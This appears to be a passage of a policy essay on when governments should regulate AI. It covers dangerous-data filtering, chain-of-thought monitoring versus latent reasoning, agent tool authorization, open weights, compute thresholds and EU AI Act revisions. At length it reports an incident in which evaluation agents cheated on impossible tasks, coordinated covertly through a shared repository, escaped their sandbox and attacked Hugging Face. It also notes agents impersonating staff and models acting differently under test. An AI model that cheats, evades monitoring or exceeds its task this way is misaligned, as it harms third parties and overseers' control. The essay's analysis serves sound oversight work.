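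The results are encouraging, but the protection had limits. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. And 300 million tokens is equal to only about 0.05% of the text used in their pretraining, so a rich and determined attacker could use far more.

Timing matters more here than for flattery. A developer can filter data cheaply before pretraining, but reliably removing material the model has already learned may mean retraining it from scratch. For a frontier model, that takes months and is extremely expensive.

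Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is the most prominent recent example of a developer removing dangerous training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

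But Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, whose pretraining was already complete. Moonshot apparently removed the material from the later training, so we can't tell from the result how well filtering before pretraining would have worked.

Removing data may achieve little when a dangerous ability is close to a useful one. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks. Without the data cuts, Moonshot's new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over that. The cuts removed 9.5 points, about a sixth of the gain. Moonshot trained the model heavily on programming, and learning to find and fix software faults also improves the ability to exploit them. Knowledge of a particular pathogen is probably easier to separate from the rest of biology.

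The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in its own tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated computer networks. No open-weight model had done this before.

Moonshot's restraint also had limited effect because the company acted alone. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same Moonshot test, so an attacker could download that model instead. A filter on one open-weight model protects the public only if equally capable developers also use one.

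### Reasoning that people can read

Most reasoning models work through a problem in ordinary words before they answer, producing a written record called a chain of thought. An engineer, or another model acting as a monitor, can read it and may notice a harmful plan before the reasoning model carries it out. Developers built models this way to get better answers, not for safety, and models that had learned from human writing did their extra work in writing too.

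The alternative is latent reasoning, in which a model passes its internal state from one step to the next without first turning it into words. When a model writes a token, it reduces thousands of numbers to one choice from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most about 17 bits of information. An internal state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. A model couldn't use all of that capacity well, but the gap explains why researchers keep working on latent reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a growing body of this work, which gives up a readable record of the reasoning to gain efficiency.

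The early results were mixed. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model by current standards, to reason with a method called Coconut, which feeds the model's internal state back in as its next input. On school mathematics problems, the model needed about a third as many steps as when it reasoned in words, but it got 34% of the answers right instead of 43%. On a logic test that required planning, it got 97% right instead of 78%. If developers can get gains like those on the logic test at a large scale, they will have a strong commercial reason to switch from reasoning in words.

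Many people at the leading companies want to keep models' reasoning readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta co-wrote the paper, which asks developers to consider how decisions about training and architecture will affect monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Pachocki said that OpenAI designs its training to minimize the chance that models learn to misstate their intentions in their reasoning. These statements show that companies know about the problem, but they don't commit any company to keep reasoning in text if a rival stops doing so.

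Readable reasoning is also an imperfect safeguard. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that a chain of thought doesn't always describe a model's motives accurately, according to Fortune. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, with an indicator for each. For example, the reasoning must exist in text, be necessary for complex tasks, and be readable by people. A move to latent reasoning would remove the text, and a model that drifted into a compressed language of its own would make the text unreadable to people.

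A developer could probably correct the drift by retraining. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a post-training objective for making reasoning easier to monitor. It is less clear what post-training could do for a model whose architecture produces no written reasoning. Engineers could try to inspect the model's internal states. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* cites an experiment by Ramjee in which such an inspection exposed misaligned reasoning even though the model's output looked harmless. But the experiment used a deliberately corrupted model, so the researchers knew what they were looking for.

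OpenAI already uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. When they flag something, more powerful systems examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. A switch to latent reasoning, which isn't written out as text, would therefore weaken this monitoring without ending it.

For now, a developer gives up little by keeping its models' reasoning readable, and it can do so without an agreement with its rivals. That would change if latent reasoning became clearly cheaper or better. A company that stayed with text would then need more computing power to get the same results, and its customers would have a reason to leave. MiniMax returned to full attention within four months because the cheaper substitute had done worse on hard problems. A developer whose substitute did better would not have that reason to go back.

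Latent reasoning poses a serious problem for the waiting rule. If it became part of the dominant design, officials following the rule would act only after most of the industry had given up the property they wanted to protect. The switch might take only one generation of models, and reversing it would probably require many developers in several countries to jointly accept worse products.

A law that required models to reason in text would prescribe a design, even though researchers might later find a way to inspect internal states that works better than reading a chain of thought. Requiring developers to measure how well they can monitor their models, and to report any decline, would depend less on the architecture.

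### The protocols that connect agents to tools

No developer acting alone can make agents' connections to other companies' software safe. The first version of the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools, was dated November 5, 2024. It had no standard method of authorization, which establishes what an agent may do and on whose behalf. The revision of March 26, 2025 added a comprehensive authorization framework, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

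The framework uses OAuth, which many websites already used. A user logs in to a service and approves certain kinds of access, and the service then issues a digital pass, called a token, to the agent's software. The agent never sees the password, and the user can cancel the token later. The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol began requiring software to specify which server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for another one.

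The protocol's text was therefore easy to change. In March 2025 its maintainers added a way to send requests in batches, then removed it 12 weeks later. They also added authorization fairly early, on the day OpenAI announced it would support the protocol.

Practice changed more slowly than the Model Context Protocol's specification. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 servers using the protocol on the open internet. It checked 119 by hand, and every one revealed its list of tools without requiring authentication. That October another security company, Astrix, examined more than 5,000 server projects and found that only 8.5% used OAuth. More than half relied on fixed keys, which may work for years after being stolen. A draft of the specification still makes authorization optional.

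The history of the web suggests how long the remaining work could take. Netscape introduced encrypted connections for websites in 1994 but left each site to decide whether to use them. In early 2017, Firefox users still loaded only about half of all pages that way. Free certificates and browser warnings then pushed most of the remaining sites to switch. A few companies make the most popular agents, so they could apply similar pressure by refusing to connect to tools without proper authorization. But the first company to refuse would have an agent that worked with fewer tools than its competitors' agents.

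Governments can help companies act together. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops mostly voluntary standards, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research into agents' security. NIST also asked for comments on how organizations should identify agents and control what they can access. By then the protocol was 15 months old and thousands of tools used it, so any new standard will have to work with existing software or give the software's owners a reason to replace it.

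### Open weights

Companies can update an old server, however slowly, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't update anyone else's copy. According to Forkast, the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, which is small enough for an ordinary hard drive, and people can run a copy on computers without an internet connection. If Moonshot, the model's developer, deleted its own files or published a safer version, the existing copies would work as before.

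The developer of a closed model who discovers a dangerous ability in it can block requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model, but an open-weight developer can do this only for people who use the model through its own service. This is why AISI calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", in a warning quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

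Officials do get some notice. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If a leading laboratory reports a new danger, governments have roughly four to seven months before anyone can download a model that poses the same danger.

The harm from a published model may not last as long as its files, because defenders can repair the software flaws it can exploit and most people will move to better models. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It published smaller versions first and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The fear looks excessive in hindsight, but the delay had little downside and let OpenAI keep the option of withholding the model, which it would have lost by publishing immediately.

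Open weights also have benefits. AISI mentions private hosting, adapting models to specific tasks and some kinds of safety research. Arrow and Fisher's argument about wilderness therefore doesn't rule out publishing weights, but it implies that developers should weigh the loss of future choices against these benefits, and give that loss more weight when they expect to learn more about a model's dangers soon.

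The practice of publishing weights is much easier to change than a published model. A developer can keep its next model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max after publishing the weights of many earlier Qwen models, and a government could restrict future releases. Neither decision would affect the models that people already have, so a rule about open weights can prevent harm from a particular model only if it takes effect before that model is released.

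### How fixed each property is

The time estimates below are rough. The one for readable reasoning is the least certain, because it depends on how well latent reasoning works in large models.

| Property | What a change requires | What fixes it in place | Who could change it, and how fast | What stays in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access during frontier training | A new operating policy | The cost of slower research | The developer, in weeks | Models that have already trained with access |
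| Learned flattery | Retraining | Biased ratings and users who enjoy flattery | The developer, in days for a bad update and months for the wider tendency | Older models that customers want to keep |
| Dangerous knowledge | Retraining, probably from the start | Pretraining on unfiltered data | The developer, in months | Earlier open-weight models |
| Readable reasoning | One developer's choice now; coordination after an industry-wide switch | Competition, if latent reasoning proves cheaper or better | Each developer now; later many together, probably over years | Models that reason internally, and the products that depend on them |
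| Authorization for agents' tools | Coordination | Thousands of existing tools | The protocol's maintainers in months; the tools' owners over years | Servers with weak authorization or none |
| A model's published weights | Irreversible | Copying | Nobody | Every copy that someone keeps |

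## What waiting costs and teaches while AI advances

Even if a safety property stays easy to change, waiting makes sense only if the harm in the meantime is bearable and officials learn something they can use. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best test of both conditions so far, because it harmed a real company and was then investigated by OpenAI and outside researchers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

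To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym. The agents ran without the full safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and they were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

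According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but joined anyway. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could disguise their cheating. OpenAI's scoring software didn't perform the check they were trying to fool, so they had nothing to gain.

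The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. In the meantime, agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The damage was small, which supports the case for waiting. Nobody died, OpenAI's customers lost no data, and Hugging Face could repair the flaws and replace the stolen credentials. But this was partly luck, since the agents were only looking for information about a test. METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the incident is weak evidence that the next one will be as mild.

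The legal consequences are still unfolding. In August, 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later. California sued on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. California alleges that OpenAI told the state's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

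California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count differently. The state is also seeking an order against the alleged practices, and that order could matter more than the penalties.

Dickinson and Frazier expect litigation to reveal information, and a state has far more power to demand it than Mark Walters had in his defamation suit. Yet California alleges that its subpoenas produced little beyond public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, and is being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If every laboratory has the problem, that is a reason for rules covering all of them.

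### Cheaper capabilities and more potential attackers

OpenAI's agents had a leading laboratory's computing power behind them, but other people will be able to do similar things for less money each year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this is about four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall for lithium batteries.

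Suppose a hacking campaign needs $1 million of computing today. At that rate, it would cost about $77,000 after one year, $5,900 after two and $455 after three. Few criminals could pay $1 million, but a small gang could manage $77,000, and almost anyone with a job could afford $455. The attackers would also need less skill, because the AI would supply much of it.

This calculation is uncertain because the tests don't measure hacking and the rate depends heavily on what one measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. At the slowest of those rates, the fall from $1 million to $455 would take about six and a half years instead of three.

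Epoch AI's best-known example of falling AI costs shows an unusually steep drop. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is roughly a 725-fold drop, while the average rate would have produced a drop of less than 50-fold.

The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, so price is not the only obstacle to misuse. Open-weight models lack that safeguard. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. A capability that a laboratory controls today might therefore run on a hobbyist's computer in about a year.

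Defenders benefit from lower prices too. At the average rate of price decline, the $400,000 worth of AI output that METR used in its investigation would cost about $31,000 a year later. Cheaper AI also doesn't seem to have led to a wave of attacks so far. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites data showing that cyber incidents stayed flat after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The data are reassuring, but they cover only about four months, and criminals may take longer to adopt a new tool.

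Falling costs make a long wait riskier than a short one. In the inequality comparing early action with waiting, H' is the harm that occurs during the wait. If more people can afford a dangerous capability every quarter, the second year of waiting will probably add more to H' than the first, even if officials learn no more from it.

### What the investigators learned

Waiting did produce useful knowledge in this case. In July OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune, 2026), and it published one on August 26, the same day METR published its own. Less than seven weeks after the attack, the public knew a good deal about what had gone wrong.

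OpenAI traced the behavior to four tendencies: the agents cheated, rarely gave up on impossible tasks, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI is training its models to report a broken task or stop safely.

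OpenAI also learned that its ordinary safeguards would probably have helped. In a later experiment, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when the company ran them with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the incident.

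A legislator could turn this into a rule requiring developers to protect internal tests about as well as public products, unless they can justify an exception. The rule wouldn't depend on whether developers keep using transformers or how they train their models. It would also cover a practice that few people outside the laboratories would have thought to regulate in 2025.

But OpenAI could have learned much of this without a break-in. An agent left the first message in the repository on May 12, and another reached the internet on May 26. A team at OpenAI noticed such activity in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the repository and caused an outage, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. Staff rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had made a new board.

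So the warning existed inside OpenAI for about six weeks without reaching the people who needed it. A government that waits for evidence has even less access to such warnings, and it can't assume that a company will pass on signs its own leaders have missed.

### Where the knowledge stopped

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the outside investigation. None covered how the behavior arose during training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Someone drafting a rule would want to know all three. OpenAI discusses them in its own account, which METR did not check.

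METR also describes practical limits on its investigation. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI but couldn't run the main model, which the company had locked away. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on other AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

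METR also admits that, while drafting, it considered whether its findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, and OpenAI eventually gave it far more data than at first. This is probably close to the best investigation that a company will allow voluntarily. An official with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

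Nobody knows how often such incidents happen. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers study the worst ones. Sometimes the victim makes an incident public, as Hugging Face did. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in another organization's evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff.

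Existing reporting laws leave large gaps. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state's main frontier AI law therefore didn't require OpenAI to report what may be the most informative AI accident to date.

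In the European Union, the answer depends on a disputed definition. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. It defines a serious incident by its results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
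- serious harm to property or the environment.

Stolen credentials and a limited loss of private data don't clearly meet any of these tests. But the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which suggests its drafters expected such reports. A company could also argue that the duty doesn't cover a research model it never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale.

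A definition based on damage also excludes near misses, which can reveal the same weakness as an accident with much less harm. American aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, partly for this reason. The agents' first messages in May would have been a useful near miss to report.

### Evidence that can't be published

Secrecy is easier to defend in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. The company redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

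This reason suits Anthropic commercially, but it is plausible. A public account of how to speed up AI research could help every rival, including careless ones, and leave governments with less time. Publication may be the wrong way to share such evidence. A company could instead give it to an agency in confidence, under reporting duties like those that Winter and Bullock propose.

But access wouldn't settle everything. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain about it. They have also disagreed about what similar evidence shows. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and poorly chosen questions.

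In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. If a developer and a reviewer with unusually good access can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, officials who see only the public version of the report can't safely use that threshold as a trigger.

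When AI advances faster, what officials learn also goes out of date sooner. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. If progress does keep accelerating, investigations of the same length will cover models that are further behind the frontier each time by the time they end.

### If AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best argument that governments still have time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. New methods can appear quickly, but organizations have to change how they work before they benefit. Electric power took about 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.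 Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt.

A test supports their view that AI still falls short of human workers in important ways. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

This result is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. AI can speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments, even if it can't yet replace its staff. But the result is a mild reason to doubt that a much larger speed-up will follow soon.

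Some forecasters also expect a long transition, but their forecasts can still include a chance of a short one. A forecaster might think full automation will probably take decades, yet see a one-in-five chance that AI will surpass every human expert within a few years. Few governments would ignore a one-in-five chance of something so disruptive when making plans, so even a forecast of fairly slow progress can be a poor reason to do nothing.

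Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for harms that come from widespread use, such as unfair hiring decisions or lost jobs. These harms can grow only as organizations adopt AI, so people have time to notice and respond. The argument is weaker for harms that need only a few users or none. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a laboratory, and the model behind most of the attack was never on sale. Slow adoption couldn't have prevented that attack, and it would do little to stop a small group from misusing a downloaded model.

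Still, OpenAI's response fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can keep AI under control by fairly ordinary means. The company isolated its systems better, limited internet access and watched its models more closely. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments, instead of simply waiting, to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself and to make society more resilient to failures that nobody can predict.

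### Acting on thin evidence

The latest *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about new risks and how to reduce them emerges slowly. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society vulnerable.

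The report also warns that some models can tell a test from real use, so a model might behave well only during tests. Extra months of testing would then add less evidence than officials expect and might make them too confident.

This states the problem fairly, but it can suggest that stronger evidence will arrive if governments are patient. In 2026 the evidence depended on which companies had an incident, whether anyone noticed, and what they chose to disclose. Governments can therefore affect how fast they learn as well as how long they wait.

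Waiting yields knowledge that regulators can use under four conditions:

1. Early failures do limited damage, so that there is still time to respond.
2. Someone outside the company finds out about them, including near misses.
3. Investigators can examine the causes, in confidence if necessary.
4. The findings still apply to current models when officials are ready to act.

The proportions of failures that meet each of the last three conditions multiply. Suppose outsiders hear of half of all failures, investigators can find the cause of half of those, and half of those findings are still useful when officials act. Regulators then learn from only one failure in eight. If outsiders heard of every failure, regulators would learn from one in four. These numbers are invented, but they show why a duty to report failures could be worth more than another year of waiting.

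False statements by chatbots meet the conditions fairly well. The harm is usually limited, victims have a reason to complain, and new models still make similar mistakes. Failures inside laboratories met the first condition in July 2026, but outsiders found out because Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and could examine the causes because OpenAI let investigators in. Governments could make detection and investigation less dependent on luck without telling developers how to build a model. If someone used an open-weight model to start a pandemic, investigators might learn a great deal, but the lesson would come too late to justify waiting.

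## Whether early AI rules can be revised

Several governments wrote AI laws without waiting for a dominant design. Those laws directly test the waiting rule's last premise, that early rules would probably be wrong and hard to undo.

### The AI Act and its missing standards

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act applies in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates come from the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and from the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its researchers updated in October 2026.

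| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests technical standards, due in April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply, including one on social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply; the standards miss a second deadline |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the amendment |
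| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The trouble was mostly with "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or helps to control a surgical robot. The Act sets requirements for these systems in general terms. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify what that level is for sorting job applications. The Commission asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to supply such details. If a company follows their published standards, regulators presume that it complies with the corresponding requirements.

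CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. By October 2026 they had completed one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Many national governments were also late setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The amendment gives both delays as reasons for the new dates.

Under the amendment, companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The amendment also moved machinery largely to its own safety law and banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

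Supporters of early law can reasonably call this a success. The amendment entered into force just over eight months after the European Commission proposed it in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. It relaxed some rules and added a new one in response to a harm that had spread since 2024.

But legislators had also set a deadline before anyone could tell companies how to meet it. Companies preparing for August 2026 couldn't be certain the date had moved until the Council approved the change on 29 June. And the EU changed the dates much more than the duties. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The European Parliament, in its press release *AI Act* (2026), also says the main provisions survived, but presents this as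 an achievement. The amendment is therefore good evidence that the EU can postpone AI rules, but weaker evidence that it can fix problems with their content.

The delay could also help to lock in existing designs. The high-risk duties don't cover a system already on the market when they begin, unless its developer later makes a significant change to the design. Even new copies of the same model are exempt. A hiring system that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the duties for years, and its developer would have a reason to avoid significant design changes. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

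### Would it have been better to wait for the standards?

The standards might not have arrived without a law. This is a difficulty for sceptics, who could take the missed deadlines as proof that the EU should have waited until the standards were ready. Roberts and Ziosi explain in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that standards which protect other people, unlike compatibility standards, usually need pressure from regulation, reputation or customers. The 50 experts on AI standards they interviewed said that few companies had adopted the existing international ones.

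The interviews also suggest that CEN and CENELEC were late because formal standards bodies struggle with complex, fast-changing technology. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that these bodies handle well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave newer technical questions to more agile organizations. They studied only standards for fairness in language models, so their advice may not suit every kind of risk.

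The EU did something similar for frontier AI. Its duties for general-purpose models applied on schedule in August 2025, although the Commission hadn't requested harmonised standards for them. Independent experts had instead drafted a voluntary code of practice in about ten months. The code can't offer the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

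The waiting rule would predict the opposite. The EU postponed its rules for hiring and lending software, where regulators have long experience of the harms, but kept to its dates for the technology that was changing fastest. This is probably because the frontier duties cover a few rich companies, while the high-risk duties cover thousands of firms in dozens of industries. The number of companies that must comply and who writes the details seem to have mattered more than whether a dominant design had emerged.

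### Compute thresholds

The AI Act's rules for frontier models depend on a number that could easily become outdated. A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. For a transformer, engineers usually estimate the pretraining part as

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses about 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

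| Law | Threshold | Other conditions | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can also designate models below it | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The fullest duties require annual revenue above $500 million | The legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | The legislature |
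| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 | None | The Secretary of Commerce |

EU law presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's law is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reports.

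The training-compute threshold is an easy way to decide which models deserve attention. Developers can estimate a model's compute before training begins, and small businesses that only use a chatbot can ignore the threshold. It works much less well as a measure of risk, especially since developers learned to improve models through reasoning.

One reason is that teaching a model to reason can improve its performance a lot with little extra computation, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to V3, the model got much better at mathematics, but the total computation stayed at around a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Both laws count reinforcement learning towards the total, but it doesn't add much.

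The thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses while answering, the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once needs only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. By a standard estimate, a model like V3 uses about 7 × 10^13 operations to write 1,000 tokens. Reasoning for 100,000 tokens first takes roughly 100 times as many operations and may let the model solve a harder problem, but it doesn't change the model's legal status.

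However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the computation per answer probably couldn't use most of it well, though developers were quickly increasing how much models could use. Pretraining also became a major source of progress again in 2026. The thresholds should therefore still catch the leading laboratories, which train on an enormous scale, but they are more likely to miss a capable follower.

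### Can anyone repair the thresholds?

Legislators could try counting the computation used in answers as well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests adding the two in logarithms:

score = a × log(training computation) + b × log(computation per answer)

With equal weights and base-10 logarithms, a model with 10^26 training operations that uses 10^14 per answer would score 40, the same as a model with 10^24 training operations that uses 10^16 per answer. The formula captures the trade-off, but nobody knows the right weights, which probably differ between fields such as mathematics and biology. Users often choose how long a model reasons, so a customer's settings could push a model over the legal threshold months after its release.

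*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives other reasons why counting the computation used to run advanced agents wouldn't be enough. Researchers understand the effects of this computation less well than those of training. Several people can divide the work between separate copies of an agent, and one agent can store results for another to use later. Agents that keep learning while they work also make it harder to separate training from use.

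*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raises a simpler option, which is to keep the threshold at 10^26 but add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover V3's reasoning successor, but also many models that pose little danger, since most new language models now reason to some extent.

The EU could adopt something like this fairly quickly. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold as technology changes and lets it add other indicators. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a change, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so it can still act if the number is outdated. But Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office needs a way to choose which of many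 models to examine.

California is less flexible. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York also put its number in the statute.

A rule that officials can update easily may have the opposite weakness of being easy to abolish. The American executive order let the Secretary of Commerce replace the threshold without asking Congress, but President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day in office, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it.

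### Sunset, sunrise and review clauses

Legislators can plan for mistakes when they write a law. The main ways to do so differ in what happens if nobody acts.

| Clause | Trigger | If nobody acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset | A date | The law expires | A useful law lapses, or legislators renew a bad one without examining it |
| Sunrise | An event, such as the publication of a standard | The duties never begin | The event never happens, or someone with an interest in delay controls it |
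| Mandatory review | A date or regular interval | The law stays as it is | Officials write a report and legislators ignore it |

Dickinson and Frazier favour sunset clauses for AI statutes. These clauses have a mixed record in the United States. Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 because it was passing them in a hurry. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and the other two lapsed in 2020 after several renewals.

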